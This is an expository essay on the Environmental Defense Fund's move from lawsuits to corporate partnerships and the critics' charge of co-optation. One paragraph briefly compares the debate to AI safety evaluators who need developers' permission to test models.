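# Environmental groups' partnerships with industry and the parallel in AI safety

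## How the Environmental Defense Fund moved from lawsuits to negotiation

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) is an American environmental organization based in New York. A small group of scientists and a lawyer set it up in 1967 to fight pollution in court. In the mid-1980s, under a new director, Fred Krupp, it also began negotiating with the companies and governments it had been suing. Its two best-known results from that period are a joint task force with McDonald's on the chain's waste and a national trading programme for sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. Environmentalists have disagreed about this approach ever since, and people who work on AI safety now have much the same disagreement about dealing with AI companies.

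In both debates, an access strategy means seeking influence by gaining entry to an organization's decisions, data or staff, usually in return for cooperation. Groups that negotiate this way are called insiders, and groups that put pressure on the same organization through protests, the press or lawsuits are called outsiders. A group can be both at different times. Critics of insiders warn of co-optation, in which a group becomes part of the institution it set out to change and gives up its goals or independence for limited gains.

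### Scientists in court

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) grew out of research on birds killed by DDT, a cheap and long-lasting insecticide. In 1963 a student gave a convulsing robin to Charles Wurster, a scientist then at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where the town was spraying its elms with DDT. Wurster and three colleagues showed that the spray was killing large numbers of birds, published the result in *Science*, and persuaded the town to stop. That took two years, and hundreds of other towns went on spraying, as Wurster recalled in an interview in EDF's *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015).

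After moving to Long Island, Wurster joined a group of scientists who met monthly in a living room. Ospreys were disappearing from the local marshes, which the county sprayed with DDT to kill mosquitoes. Residents had been writing letters about the spraying for ten years without effect. After a local newspaper published a letter by Wurster, Victor Yannacone called him. Yannacone was a lawyer who was already suing the county's mosquito commission over a fish kill and needed expert witnesses. His slogan, "Sue the bastards," became EDF's unofficial motto. The scientists wrote affidavits, Yannacone filed them in 1966, and within weeks a judge ordered the commission to stop using DDT temporarily.

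The judge later dismissed the case, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the legal right to sue) because they had no financial stake in the outcome. But the county never went back to DDT, and the state legislature banned it in 1971.

The group wanted to repeat this on a national scale. It first asked the National Audubon Society, an old and cautious bird-protection organization, to house a legal defence fund. Audubon's leaders refused. According to Delaney's *Environmental Defense Fund Is Founded* (2023), the founders then went ahead on their own with money from the Ford Foundation and a little from an Audubon memorial fund. In a prospectus from about 1970, held in Stony Brook University's *Environmental Defense Fund Archive*, they argued that scientific knowledge influences public policy far more when a scientist presents it as testimony under oath than when it appears in a journal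 or an advisory report.

The federal campaign against DDT applied that theory. *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974), a legal commentary on the case, recounts that EDF petitioned two cabinet secretaries in 1969 without success. EDF then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which accepted its right to sue in 1970. In January 1971 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then only weeks old, announced under court order that it intended to cancel every remaining registration of DDT. A seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses followed. In June 1972 the agency cancelled the remaining crop uses, leaving exceptions for public health, quarantine and exports, and in December 1973 the appeals court upheld the decision.

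Judging how much the lawsuits achieved requires estimating what would have happened without them. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) reports that American use of DDT had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s. It attributes the decline to resistant insects and better pesticides as well as to public concern and government restrictions. EDF's suit clearly forced the EPA to act in January 1971, but farmers were already abandoning DDT, so the 1959 figure is the wrong baseline for measuring the suit's effect. The same difficulty arises in judging every deal that EDF later made.

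### Why lawsuits came under strain

By the early 1980s environmental law had changed, largely because environmentalists had won. Congress had passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972, and further statutes on drinking water, toxic substances and hazardous waste. Much of this legislation relied on command-and-control regulation, which prescribes an emission rate or a technology for each source of pollution. A rule might require a power plant to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from its exhaust. Such rules suit litigation because a lawyer can compare what a factory emits with what its permit allows. Thomas Lyon, who studies business and the environment at the University of Michigan, wrote in the magazine Resources that the new statutes gave environmental groups plenty of violators to pursue.

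Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, had campaigned against what he called government overreach. His first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, and his budget director cut the agency's budget by 21% and its staff by 26% in two years, according to *The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon and colleagues, 2017). The EPA's regional offices sent 79% fewer civil cases to headquarters. The agency's historian, Wisman, counted 4,365 fewer employees in *EPA History (1970-1985)* (1985) and described those who stayed as thoroughly demoralized.

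Congress's auditors at the GAO examined 43 cases that the EPA had withdrawn after sending them to the Justice Department. Their report, *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982), found no obvious impropriety, though some files lacked the usual paperwork. The auditors checked only whether the agency had followed reasonable procedures, so the report doesn't show whether a better-staffed agency would have taken the polluters to court.

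The evidence poorly supports the common claim that weak enforcement pushed EDF away from litigation, because private lawsuits became more useful when the government stopped enforcing the law. Lyon describes how "citizen suits", in which environmental groups take violators to court themselves, became an essential part of the American compliance system in the 1980s, above all under the Clean Water Act. The timing doesn't fit either. Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, and William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's respected first administrator, returned that May. Sellers and colleagues found that by late 1983 the administration was trying to restore the agency's leadership and resources, and Krupp didn't arrive at EDF until a year later. The Gorsuch years did, however, tie up lawyers in defending gains the movement thought it had already secured.

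Stalled legislation better explains EDF's move to negotiation. A court can order a company or an agency to obey a statute, but it cannot pass a new one, which acid rain required. EDF could keep winning cases under existing laws without removing any of the sulphur that caused acid rain. Most environmentalists wanted the federal government to make utilities install scrubbers, but the utilities said the cost would ruin them. By the end of Reagan's presidency in January 1989, after years of dispute, Congress had considered and rejected some 70 acid rain bills, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*.

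### Krupp, Dudek and the economists

James Tripp, a lawyer who worked at EDF from 1973 to 2019 and was its general counsel for much of that time, traces its change of method to the years before Krupp, whom popular accounts tend to credit with it. Tripp writes in *Richard B. Stewart* (2021) that EDF already had a part-time economist when he joined, and that in 1976 it became the first national environmental organization to hire a full-time economist with a doctorate, Zach Willey, for its office in Berkeley, California. Around the same time William Vickrey, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, testified for EDF in a dispute over New York bridge tolls and argued for charges that reflect congestion.

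The clearest forerunner of the later strategy came from California in 1978, six years before Krupp joined EDF. EDF threatened to sue the Pacific Gas and Electric Company over its plan to build ten power plants, while also working with the company's officials to show that other sources of energy would be more profitable. Willey and a colleague, Dan Kirschner, built a computer model to compare the financial consequences of different investment plans. They found that efficient buildings and appliances, renewable energy and small generators could meet demand more cheaply than the large coal and nuclear plants that California's utilities wanted.

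Krupp became executive director in October 1984, at age 30. He too was a litigator, and had founded the Connecticut Fund for the Environment, which successfully sued Upjohn for dumping toxic waste into a river, as Brennan relates in *Krupp, Fred*. But a Yale professor had once told him that environmental problems could be solved if people lowered their voices, and he wanted to try economic approaches. The organization he took over was small, with 35,000 members and a $3 million budget.

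The change cost EDF money almost at once. After Krupp made his intentions known, one of its major donors left, and the budget gap forced him to lay off seven of his 47 staff. Fialka (2016) recounts this in *The epic journey of a modest proposal* but does not name the donor or the sum. Supporters who give to an organization because it fights companies may well stop giving when it starts talking to them, and EDF lost this donor before it had reached any agreement with a company.

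By the spring of 1985 Krupp had found enough money to hire another economist, Dan Dudek, a college professor who specialized in agriculture. Tripp remembers him joining the New York office late that year. Dudek wanted to put into practice what is now called cap-and-trade, an idea the Canadian economist John Dales had published in 1968. A government sets a legal limit on total emissions and divides it into permits, called allowances, which polluters may buy and sell. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to one that can't. Each company chooses its own technology. Krupp later recalled that he couldn't tell whether Dudek was "loony" or a great visionary, but hired him anyway. In 1986 Krupp made the public case for the wider strategy in an article.

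EDF kept suing after it began to negotiate. Tripp describes a committee of lawyers and law professors that approved scores of requests to start or join cases over the following decades, and EDF won Supreme Court cases as lead plaintiff in 1994 and 2007. Companies that negotiated with EDF after 1984 were dealing with an organization that could still take them to court, which makes it harder to credit the results to cooperation alone.

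### A private agreement and a binding law

EDF's two famous successes were different kinds of deal, though both came from negotiation and people often cite them together as proof that negotiation works.

The task force with McDonald's, in 1990 and 1991, was a voluntary agreement with one company. It is an example of what political scientists call private politics, in which campaigns or partnerships try to change a company's conduct directly, without new law. Only the company's management has to consent, so such an agreement can go ahead while Congress is deadlocked. However, it does not bind competitors, and if the company breaks its promise, the main penalty is bad publicity.

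EDF's staff helped the White House design the sulphur dioxide programme, and Congress made it law as part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Passing such a law takes a president's support and majorities in both houses, but compliance then no longer depends on anyone's goodwill. The plants covered by the programme had to hold an allowance for every ton they emitted, whether or not they had any relationship with EDF, and faced a fine if they fell short.

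The two cases also require different counterfactuals. The first is what McDonald's would have done anyway, under pressure from customers and from groups campaigning against it. The second is what Congress would have passed on acid rain, and when, if EDF had not worked with the White House.

Lyon argues in Resources that private agreements may draw political effort away from regulation where effective regulation is within reach, and that they do the most good where special interests have blocked it altogether. He adds that environmental groups sued agencies so often that voluntary agreements between industry and government became popular, partly because such agreements are harder to enforce in court.

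People in AI safety face a similar choice. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Third-party evaluators, such as the research organization METR, test a developer's models or review its safety claims. An evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release, just as EDF needed McDonald's to give it access. Those who accept such terms hope to make the models safer and to learn things that lawmakers will need. Others fear that the companies gain a reputation for safety while giving up little. Both sides look to the environmental movement because it has debated the same question for some forty years and has results they can cite.

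## The argument for working with companies

Krupp set out the case for his strategy in the Wall Street Journal in November 1986, two years after he took over EDF. He said environmentalism had already passed through two stages. The first was the protection of wild land in Theodore Roosevelt's time, which gave the country its national parks and forests. The second began with the biologist Rachel Carson, whose warnings about pesticides in the 1960s led to antipollution laws and lawsuits to enforce them. Krupp proposed a third stage, in which environmentalists would care about "economic well-being", form "coalitions of former enemies", and stop assuming that either business or nature had to lose. He also promised that this was not "in any way a repudiation of the second stage". *Thirty Years of Third-Stage Environmentalism*, an otherwise critical HuffPost essay, quotes that promise.

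In March 2018 Krupp published *Fourth Wave Environmentalism Fully Embraces Business* in the same newspaper. He wrote that partnerships and market-based policies had become standard practice, though too many environmentalists still regarded business as the enemy. His new argument was that cheap sensors, satellites and data analysis would let partners measure their results precisely and catch companies that claimed credit without doing the work.

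Between those two articles, Gwen Ruta, EDF's vice president for corporate partnerships, had to defend the strategy. EDF had once helped BP test a carbon-trading system, and journalists began asking about it after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Ruta joked that admitting you had worked with BP was now like admitting you had dined with the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Her reply, *Why Environmentalists Must Work with Big Corporations*, published by Trellis, is the plainest short statement of EDF's reasoning.

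### The premises

The argument starts from the failings of government. Ruta wrote that federal leadership on climate had been missing for most of the decade, while big companies could cut emissions at once. Krupp made the same point in 2017, when EDF welcomed a new Walmart climate programme while Washington was, in his words, "largely on the sidelines". Even a sceptical article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review acknowledges that executives can move at a speed almost inconceivable in politics, and that a multinational's decisions reach places where diplomacy often fails. Most environmental groups first saw partnerships as a stopgap until Congress regulated again. They continued because decades passed without a major new regulatory law. The argument depends on the judgement that a law is out of reach, which a group has to keep reassessing.

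Ruta also argued from the size of the companies, writing that persuading one Walmart buyer to choose greener products has the same effect as persuading the 200 million people who shop there. Nichols-Vinueza's *Evaluating NGO-Corporate Partnership Effectiveness*, a Duke University master's project based on interviews with 27 EDF staff, reports that about 90% of Walmart's environmental footprint lies outside its own operations. The staff gave the example of a policy, developed with EDF's help, under which Walmart agreed to phase out some chemicals that were legal but known to harm vulnerable people. Several other large companies soon adopted similar policies. Still, a buyer has to keep prices competitive, so the leverage is greatest where the greener product costs little or nothing extra.

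Working inside a company can also turn up facts that no outsider could collect. In 2010 EDF placed 51 business students in 47 large companies to look for wasted energy. According to EDF's *The best advice money can't buy*, one of them, Jen Snook, put $50 monitors in AT&T's equipment rooms and calculated that switching off the lights when the rooms were empty would cut the electricity used for lighting them by up to 80%. But some of Krupp's own examples from 2018 show that a group needs a company's permission less when instruments can measure pollution from the road or from orbit. EDF mapped methane leaks in Boston, Chicago and Dallas with sensors on Google Street View cars, and it was working with Dutch scientists to measure emissions from a satellite.

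The economists argued that companies find cheaper solutions than regulators prescribe. Joseph Goffman, an EDF lawyer who helped write the acid rain proposal, said in EDF's *Acid Rain Cuts Hold Important, Affordable Lessons For Global Warming* that trading had cut pollution far more cheaply than anyone had thought possible. Partners can similarly agree on a result and let the company's engineers or suppliers work out how to reach it. Sturcken (2024), in *Walmart's Project Gigaton win shows how to cut emissions*, gives an example from farming, where more precise use of fertilizer saved growers money and cut emissions. A good objection in the HuffPost essay is that once environmentalists have promised that everyone gains, industry can dismiss any policy that costs it money as old-fashioned. That could happen even if all the promised savings were real.

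Finally, EDF's supporters say that both parties listen to a group that offers solutions. Their best evidence is Project 88, a bipartisan effort to apply market methods to environmental problems. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (University of Pittsburgh Institute of Politics, 2008) traces the project to a walk in Central Park in May 1988 by friends who included two EDF board members, an EDF staff member and the Democratic senator Tim Wirth. Their acid rain proposals won over aides in a Republican White House and then the leaders of a Democratic Congress. But EDF hadn't yet worked with McDonald's in 1988. The episode supports offering politicians a market-based plan, but it is weak evidence that working with companies makes politicians more willing to listen. EDF's recruitment of BP to a coalition in favour of climate legislation, which Ruta cites, is a better example.

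### The rules EDF set for itself

EDF takes no money from the companies it works with. Ruta explained in its 2010 annual report that this keeps the staff objective and frees them to set harder goals and share what they learn with other companies. Nichols-Vinueza points out that a consultant who hopes for another contract, by contrast, has a reason to go easy on a client that misses its targets. Foundations fund EDF's work instead, but its business team finds it hard to raise enough money and to match what donors care about with what companies have agreed to do.

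The rule has exceptions. In the United States, EDF's *Corporate giving policy* bars gifts from any company that EDF works with or that its advocacy or lawsuits affect. The policy bars gifts from fossil fuel companies everywhere, but EDF may accept other corporate gifts abroad after a review. EDF also invites some American companies to raise money for it from their customers and staff, on terms set out in *Cause marketing and fundraising requests*.

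Publishing the results stops the partner from keeping an innovation to itself and gives rival companies something to copy. It also brings the partner good publicity. But EDF has a reason to present each project as a success when it publishes, because it chose the project and needs other companies to follow.

EDF also keeps the right to criticise and sue its partners, so that no company can use a partnership to avoid either. Ruta pointed out that EDF had attacked BP's response to the spill. She added that EDF doesn't help companies comply with environmental law, which is their own responsibility. Otherwise a company could win praise for doing what the law already requires.

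These freedoms help only if the staff use them. Twelve of the 27 people Nichols-Vinueza interviewed wanted EDF to set firmer expectations at the start of a partnership. Some projects had dragged on after their original sponsor in the company left, or because the people in charge had no authority to carry them out. The staff wanted EDF to be more willing to walk away.

### The Walton money

In November 2013 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR) published the most damaging challenge to the no-money rule. EDF had received $66 million since 2005 from the Walton Family Foundation. The Waltons, heirs of Walmart's founder, owned more than half of the company's stock and held several board seats, including the chair. Over the previous two years the foundation had supplied about an eighth of EDF's annual budget of roughly $100 million. Meanwhile EDF's staff were praising Walmart in the press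 and telling readers that EDF took no money from the company. The New York Times had repeated the claim and had to run a correction.

The Walton Family Foundation's two favourite environmental groups were EDF and Conservation International, both Walmart partners. Together they received almost 40% of the $93 million the foundation gave to environmental causes in 2013, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Here Are the Environmental Groups the Walton Family Is Showering With Cash*.

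When a journalist asked whether EDF could still criticise Walmart, Elizabeth Sturcken, an EDF managing director, answered that the foundation was independent and separately governed. Her colleague Murray wrote in *Why EDF celebrates Walmart's environmental gains* that the grants paid for habitat and conservation work and were public record. Sam Walton, a member of the family, was one of about 40 EDF trustees, but Murray explained that trustees had to withdraw from decisions about businesses they were connected with. Murray added that EDF remained willing to "protest, pressure, and sue", and that critics should judge it by its environmental results.

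The reply addresses direct control. No Walton had to approve what EDF said about the company, and the grants didn't pay for the Walmart project. But an organization that depends on one family for an eighth of its budget has a reason to avoid embarrassing that family's company, whatever the grants are for, and the reply doesn't address that incentive. ILSR also doesn't show that the money changed anything EDF said. It cites a magazine article that relied on EDF as one of three sources and wrongly reported that Walmart's emissions had fallen by 20%, when they had risen by 14% since 2005, but it doesn't say that the figure came from EDF. A captured group would be expected to praise Walmart, but so would a group that was pleased with its project.

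### FedEx's hybrid trucks

EDF and FedEx began work on a cleaner delivery truck in 2000. They set performance targets, invited manufacturers to bid, and picked Eaton, a maker of truck components, from more than 20 that showed interest. The new truck combined a smaller diesel engine with an electric motor. It was meant to emit 90% less soot and 75% less smog-forming pollution than FedEx's standard 1999 model, and to go 50% further on a gallon. EDF's *FedEx Express Introduces Hybrid Electric Truck* (2003) announced an order for 20 trucks and said the programme could replace FedEx's 30,000 medium-duty trucks within ten years.

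According to Stanford GSB's *FedEx and Environmental Defense* (2006), FedEx tested the prototypes itself and reported that they beat two of the targets, with 96% less soot and 57% better fuel economy. A large part of the soot reduction came from exhaust filters, as CNNMoney's *Hybrid Magic for Trucks* (2005) reported, but EDF's 2010 annual report credited the whole 96% to "our hybrid truck technology".

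The truck worked, but it was too expensive. According to *Costly but green* (Teschler, 2006), a fund manager who challenged the programme at a shareholder meeting said FedEx's chief executive had conceded that the hybrids made no economic sense. By October 2008 FedEx had 172 hybrids. Automotive Fleet (2008) reported that the hybrid engines still cost 75% more than ordinary ones, and that FedEx blamed other companies for not ordering enough to bring the price down. After converting another 92 trucks, FedEx had 264 hybrids, less than 1% of the 30,000. Since 2004 the hybrids had saved 150,000 gallons of fuel and about 1,500 metric tons of carbon dioxide.

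EDF measured success by how far the idea spread. Before the project, there were no midsize hybrid trucks on the road. By 2010, EDF counted more than 100 fleets buying hybrid trucks and 25 American truck makers developing them, though a fleet that bought one truck counted the same as a fleet that bought hundreds. FedEx has since changed its goal and now promises that all its delivery vehicles will be zero-emission by 2040, as EDF notes in *Reimagining business for a sustainable future*.

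The political result may be more interesting. FedEx joined EDF in lobbying for government incentives for cleaner trucks, and described itself as the only transportation company to call publicly for fuel-efficiency standards for medium and heavy trucks. A company that has already paid for a cleaner technology can benefit when the law makes its competitors pay for it too. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the same motive at Dell, which lobbied unsuccessfully for compulsory computer recycling after setting up its own scheme.

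### Walmart's billion tons

EDF began working with Walmart in 2005 and opened an office near its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, two years later. It first persuaded the company to promise a cut of 20 million metric tons of greenhouse gases from its supply chain. Project Gigaton followed in 2017, when Walmart asked its suppliers to reduce, avoid or sequester a billion metric tons by 2030, fifty times the earlier goal. EDF helped set the new goal and reviewed the science and the incoming data.

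In February 2024 Walmart said that its suppliers had reached the goal of a billion tons more than six years early. More than 5,900 suppliers had signed up, and those that reported accounted for about 75% of its American product sales, according to Walmart (2024). They were only about 5% of all its suppliers, the Stanford Social Innovation Review estimated.

In a mostly congratulatory post, Sturcken acknowledged that the billion-ton total is based on suppliers' own reports and includes projected and avoided emissions through 2030 as well as cuts already made. An avoided ton is one that a supplier says it would otherwise have emitted, so a growing supplier can report large savings while its actual emissions rise. Walmart also takes credit for every reduction a supplier reports to it, which may include cuts on goods sold through other retailers. The billion tons, which Sturcken compared to Japan's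 emissions in a year, add up many years of savings, some still to come.

So the programme met its target without showing whether emissions from Walmart's supply chain went down. Sturcken asked the company to publish those emissions in full and set a new target for them. Walmart said it would continue the project and improve its estimates but, according to Retail Dive, did not specify a new goal. Few competitors followed. Target pledged to get 80% of its suppliers to set climate goals, while Costco resisted its shareholders' request to press suppliers to cut emissions.

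EDF's partnership with KKR, an investment firm that buys and runs other companies, started in 2008. The year before, KKR and another firm had consulted EDF about buying a Texas utility, and EDF reports that eight coal plants were then cancelled. The new programme looked for savings across the companies KKR owned and used a stricter method to measure them. According to EDF's *Three Companies Find Ways to Save Money and Resources* (2009), the partners adjusted the first year's figures to count only improvements in efficiency, because the recession was also reducing the companies' output and pollution. KKR (2013) reported that the companies had avoided 1.8 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012 and gained an estimated $917 million in lower costs and extra revenue.

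Because the savings were so large, a profit-seeking owner might have made some of them without EDF. KKR's and Walmart's totals don't show how much, because they include no comparison with similar companies outside the programme. Researchers have made such comparisons for voluntary environmental schemes in general, and Nichols-Vinueza's review of their work found that the schemes usually have a real but limited effect on the companies that join.

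## The argument that partnership is co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the word co-optation its academic meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency needed local support, so it gave the region's established farm institutions a say in its agricultural work. These institutions shifted the programme towards their own interests and those of better-off farmers. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to the organization. He distinguished formal co-optation, in which the newcomers publicly share responsibility, from informal co-optation, in which they share power.

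In Tennessee, the organization that let others in changed as a result. EDF hopes that companies will change in the same way when they let it in, while its critics fear that EDF will change instead. Selznick returned to the subject for the book's fiftieth anniversary. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals, which suggests that he thought some compromise was tolerable.

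William Gamson, another sociologist, made the idea easier to test in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He distinguished acceptance from benefits. A group wins acceptance when its opponent recognizes it as a legitimate representative of its cause, and it wins benefits when its supporters get some of what they wanted. He called acceptance without benefits co-optation. By that standard, meetings with a chief executive and joint press releases are only acceptance, and the benefit would be less pollution than there would have been without the partnership.

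### The critics and the groups' replies

Some of the earliest complaints came from people who lived near the pollution. In early 1990 community groups in the South and Southwest, among them the SouthWest Organizing Project in New Mexico, wrote to ten of the largest environmental organizations, including EDF. They objected that the organizations claimed to speak for them but had few people of colour on their staffs and boards, and that some took money from polluting companies. People living beside a factory usually have no part in the discussions when a national group and a company agree on what counts as an improvement.

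In 1995, the investigative journalist Mark Dowie broadened the attack in *The Fourth Wave*. He argued that the large organizations stopped being outsiders in the 1970s, when they hired lawyers and lobbyists to work in Washington, and that by the 1990s they were indistinguishable from other political players. His examples of the latest stage of this change were tradable pollution permits and EDF's agreement with McDonald's. Most of the big groups had more than doubled their membership in the 1980s, and the Clinton administration had recruited from nearly all of them. Yet Dowie wrote that in the administration's first two years, Congress passed only one arguably meaningful environmental law, a weakened desert protection act. He put his hope in angry local campaigns, which he called a fourth wave, a term Krupp later used for sensors and satellites.

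Dowie shows that the environmental laws missed their goals, but he is less convincing about the cause. For instance, he reports that oil spills in and around American waters rose by 196% between 1970 and 1985, a period that ended before EDF's best-known partnerships began. He also did not want negotiation to stop. He suggested that the national groups divide up the work, with EDF doing the negotiating.

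In a March 2010 cover story for The Nation, Johann Hari made the harsher charge that many green organizations were taking cash from the world's worst polluters and "burying science-based environmentalism in return". The magazine invited replies, and those by Dorsey, Koenig and colleagues in *Conservation Groups & Corporate Cash* differed widely. Greenpeace, Amazon Watch and the Center for Biological Diversity broadly supported Hari. The National Wildlife Federation called his article a work of fiction, and the Sierra Club accused him of distorting reality. The Nature Conservancy, a large land-conservation group, called the article inaccurate and incomplete but named no errors.

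The writer Naomi Klein later argued that the big green groups were doing more harm than good. Genevieve LeBaron, an academic who studies activism, defended her in *Green NGOs cannot take big business cash and save planet*, an article in The Conversation. LeBaron thought the groups had come to see companies as allies and markets as an acceptable way to pursue environmental goals, and that companies hadn't simply taken them over.

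These critics describe several ways a partnership could go wrong. The group may come to depend on the company's money, or drop the issues its partner dislikes. It may give the company a good reputation it hasn't earned. People may move between the two organizations and keep their old loyalties, and a voluntary agreement may prevent a law from being passed. These claims need different evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

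### Dependence on money

A group that relies on a company's grants has a reason not to offend the company. If that reason affects what the group does, its public positions should move towards the company's after the money arrives, and further than those of similar groups without a grant. If the group already held the same position before the grant, or keeps attacking the company afterwards, the money hasn't changed the group's position.

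One of Hari's main examples does badly on this test. He said that Jay Hair, president of the National Wildlife Federation from 1981 to 1995, had started the practice of taking polluters' money. Hair's widow, Leah, replied that corporate contributions never exceeded 1% of the federation's budget in those years. Companies did pay for a council that Hair set up in 1982 for them to talk with environmentalists, but none of that money went into the federation's regular budget. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the federation started a class action against Exxon, and Hair protested at the company's shareholder meeting. In his rejoinder, Hari didn't dispute the lawsuit or the figures, but answered that other groups, such as Conservation International, had since taken the practice much further.

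Better examples come from outside the environmental movement. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes how Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks until 2010, when it abruptly stopped. It had received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. In 2014 the Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, supported a power company that wanted regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken the state's energy-efficiency goals. The branch copied its comments word for word from the company's lobbying material, in a year when the company had doubled its donations. The regulators cited those comments when they cut the efficiency goals by 90%. In St. Louis, Peabody Coal explained "We only give money to our friends" when it ended its grants to the local NAACP branch, which had criticised coal in comments to the EPA.

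Bertrand and colleagues studied federal rulemaking as a whole to find out how common this is. An American agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before issuing the final version. Officials expect a company to argue for its own interests, so they may give more weight to a charity or research group that agrees with the company. The researchers collected the comments that organizations filed between 2003 and 2016 and records of the grants that corporate foundations reported to the tax authorities. Their sample contained 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. For each pair of corporate donor and nonprofit, they checked year by year whether both had commented on the same rule.

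A nonprofit commented on the same rule as a given company in only 0.175% of cases, since most nonprofits have no interest in most rules. The likelihood was 76% higher if the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, after accounting for how often each pair tended to comment on the same rules. The increase was 46% in the strictest version of the analysis, which also accounted for how active each organization was in a given year. In that version, donations made the year after a comment had no such link to it. A general overlap of interests between company and nonprofit would not easily explain that timing.

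The evidence that grants changed what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. After a donation, the wording of the donor's and grantee's comments became more similar by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small and only marginally significant shift. Donations made no detectable difference to how negative the comments were about the proposed rule. So the grantees weren't using similar words to oppose their donors, but the test doesn't show that they moved towards the donors' opinions.

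Agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. Their published discussions of the final rules were 16% of a standard deviation closer to those companies' comments than to other companies'. Agencies that often name commenters cited those companies 33% more often, but the difference across all agencies was much smaller. The researchers compared comments with the agency's explanation of a rule, rather than with the rule itself, so they measured attention more directly than influence.

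Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, nonprofits sell their comments. In the second, which they call facilitation, a company gives a nonprofit that already agrees with it the means to speak up. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the grant will overestimate the company's independent support. But only a nonprofit that sells its comments has given up its goals. The Sierra Club took more than $25 million from gas companies between 2007 and 2010, according to a Time report that The Conversation cites. This looks more like facilitation, because the club was already fighting coal, which competes with gas.

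Most corporate giving probably has nothing to do with politics. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by four of the same economists, estimated that 6.3% of it was politically motivated. That amount was still 2.5 times what companies' political action committees gave each year, so it matters to anyone tracing corporate influence. But a corporate grant is poor evidence on its own that a company has bought the recipient's opinion.

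### A narrower agenda

A group can keep its opinions and still change if it spends its time on the problems its partners are willing to discuss. LeBaron argues that cooperation with companies has shifted effort into eco-labels, certification and better packaging while total consumption keeps rising. Her example is a WWF and Coca-Cola campaign to save polar bears, which drove sales of more than a billion cans of Coke with a white bear on them.

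In *Is Big Business Buying Out the Environmental Movement?* (2007), Philip Mattera saw a similar danger at Walmart. He thought the company was using its green programme to distract from its treatment of workers and to separate environmentalists from the broader movement against it. He considered technical improvements to a company's operations a job for consultants, and wondered why anyone would pay dues to a green group whose agenda was nearly the same as General Electric's.

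Testing this claim would require comparing what a group worked on before and after a partnership with what groups without partnerships worked on over the same period. If the partnered group dropped the issues that would cost the company most while the others kept pursuing them, the critics would be right. Continued lawsuits count against the claim, and EDF has brought many since 1984, but their number matters less than whether any threatened a partner.

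The exchange in The Nation included one such dispute. The Center for Biological Diversity had asked the EPA to determine a safe level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Center put that level at 350 parts per million or less, and the actual level at the time was 387. Kieran Suckling, the Center's director, wrote that a faction in the Sierra Club publicly opposed the request and tried to persuade other groups to support a vote in Congress to stop the EPA from making the determination. Carl Pope, the club's executive director, replied that lawyers could legitimately disagree about strategy and that the club had always supported the deepest cuts in line with the science.

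Hari saw the influence of corporate money in such positions, but even Suckling wrote that the big groups' motives were unclear. They may have believed that a climate bill could pass only if the EPA stayed out of the way. Bill McKibben, who founded the climate campaign 350.org, suggested another reason some of them had been slow to join his campaign. They had grown up saving particular canyons and passing limited laws, and the fossil fuel industry was a far larger opponent. The studies by Bertrand and colleagues don't settle this question, because they record the rules that a nonprofit commented on, while a narrowed agenda would show up mainly in the subjects it stopped raising.

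### Legitimacy lent to the company

A company can also gain from a partnership in which the group gives up nothing. The Sierra Club let Clorox put the club's logo on Green Works, a line of cleaning products, and received 5% of the revenue, according to Resources. Pope said the club had spent four months checking that the products met the EPA's strictest standard, and that in two years nobody had produced evidence against their environmental claims. But according to Hari's rejoinder to Dorsey and colleagues, Christine MacDonald reports in her book *Green, Inc.* that Pope approved the deal without a rigorous check. She also quotes the co-chair of the club's toxics committee as saying, "We never approved the product line."

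Both accounts could be partly true, since a review by the club's managers isn't the same as approval by its toxics committee. The payment is harder to defend, because a club that earns more as a product sells more has a reason to decide that the product deserves its logo. Thomas Lyon, the Michigan business professor, adds in Resources that an endorsement can raise total pollution if it increases sales enough, even when production has become cleaner.

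The Nature Conservancy's long relationship with BP became an embarrassment after the company's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. An editor's note above Hari's *The Wrong Kind of Green* quotes the Washington Post, which reported that the relationship had given BP an Earth-friendly image and helped the Conservancy pursue its own causes. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021) used the same spill to study the risk that a later scandal in a partner's industry poses to a group.

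If criticism of a company falls after it partners with an environmental group while its pollution stays the same, the group has given the company a reputation it didn't earn. The company may deserve the better reputation if its pollution falls too. A test for co-optation therefore has to measure both criticism and pollution.

Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, examined conflict and collaboration between 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies. A company that is already improving might both attract partners and escape protests, so they used differences in companies' and groups' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to conflict. The effect depended on the partner. Companies faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits after they collaborated with a group that had many connections in the movement and a reason to speak well of them, or with a combative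 group known for mobilizing the grass roots. Criticism from other sources, including the media, also declined.

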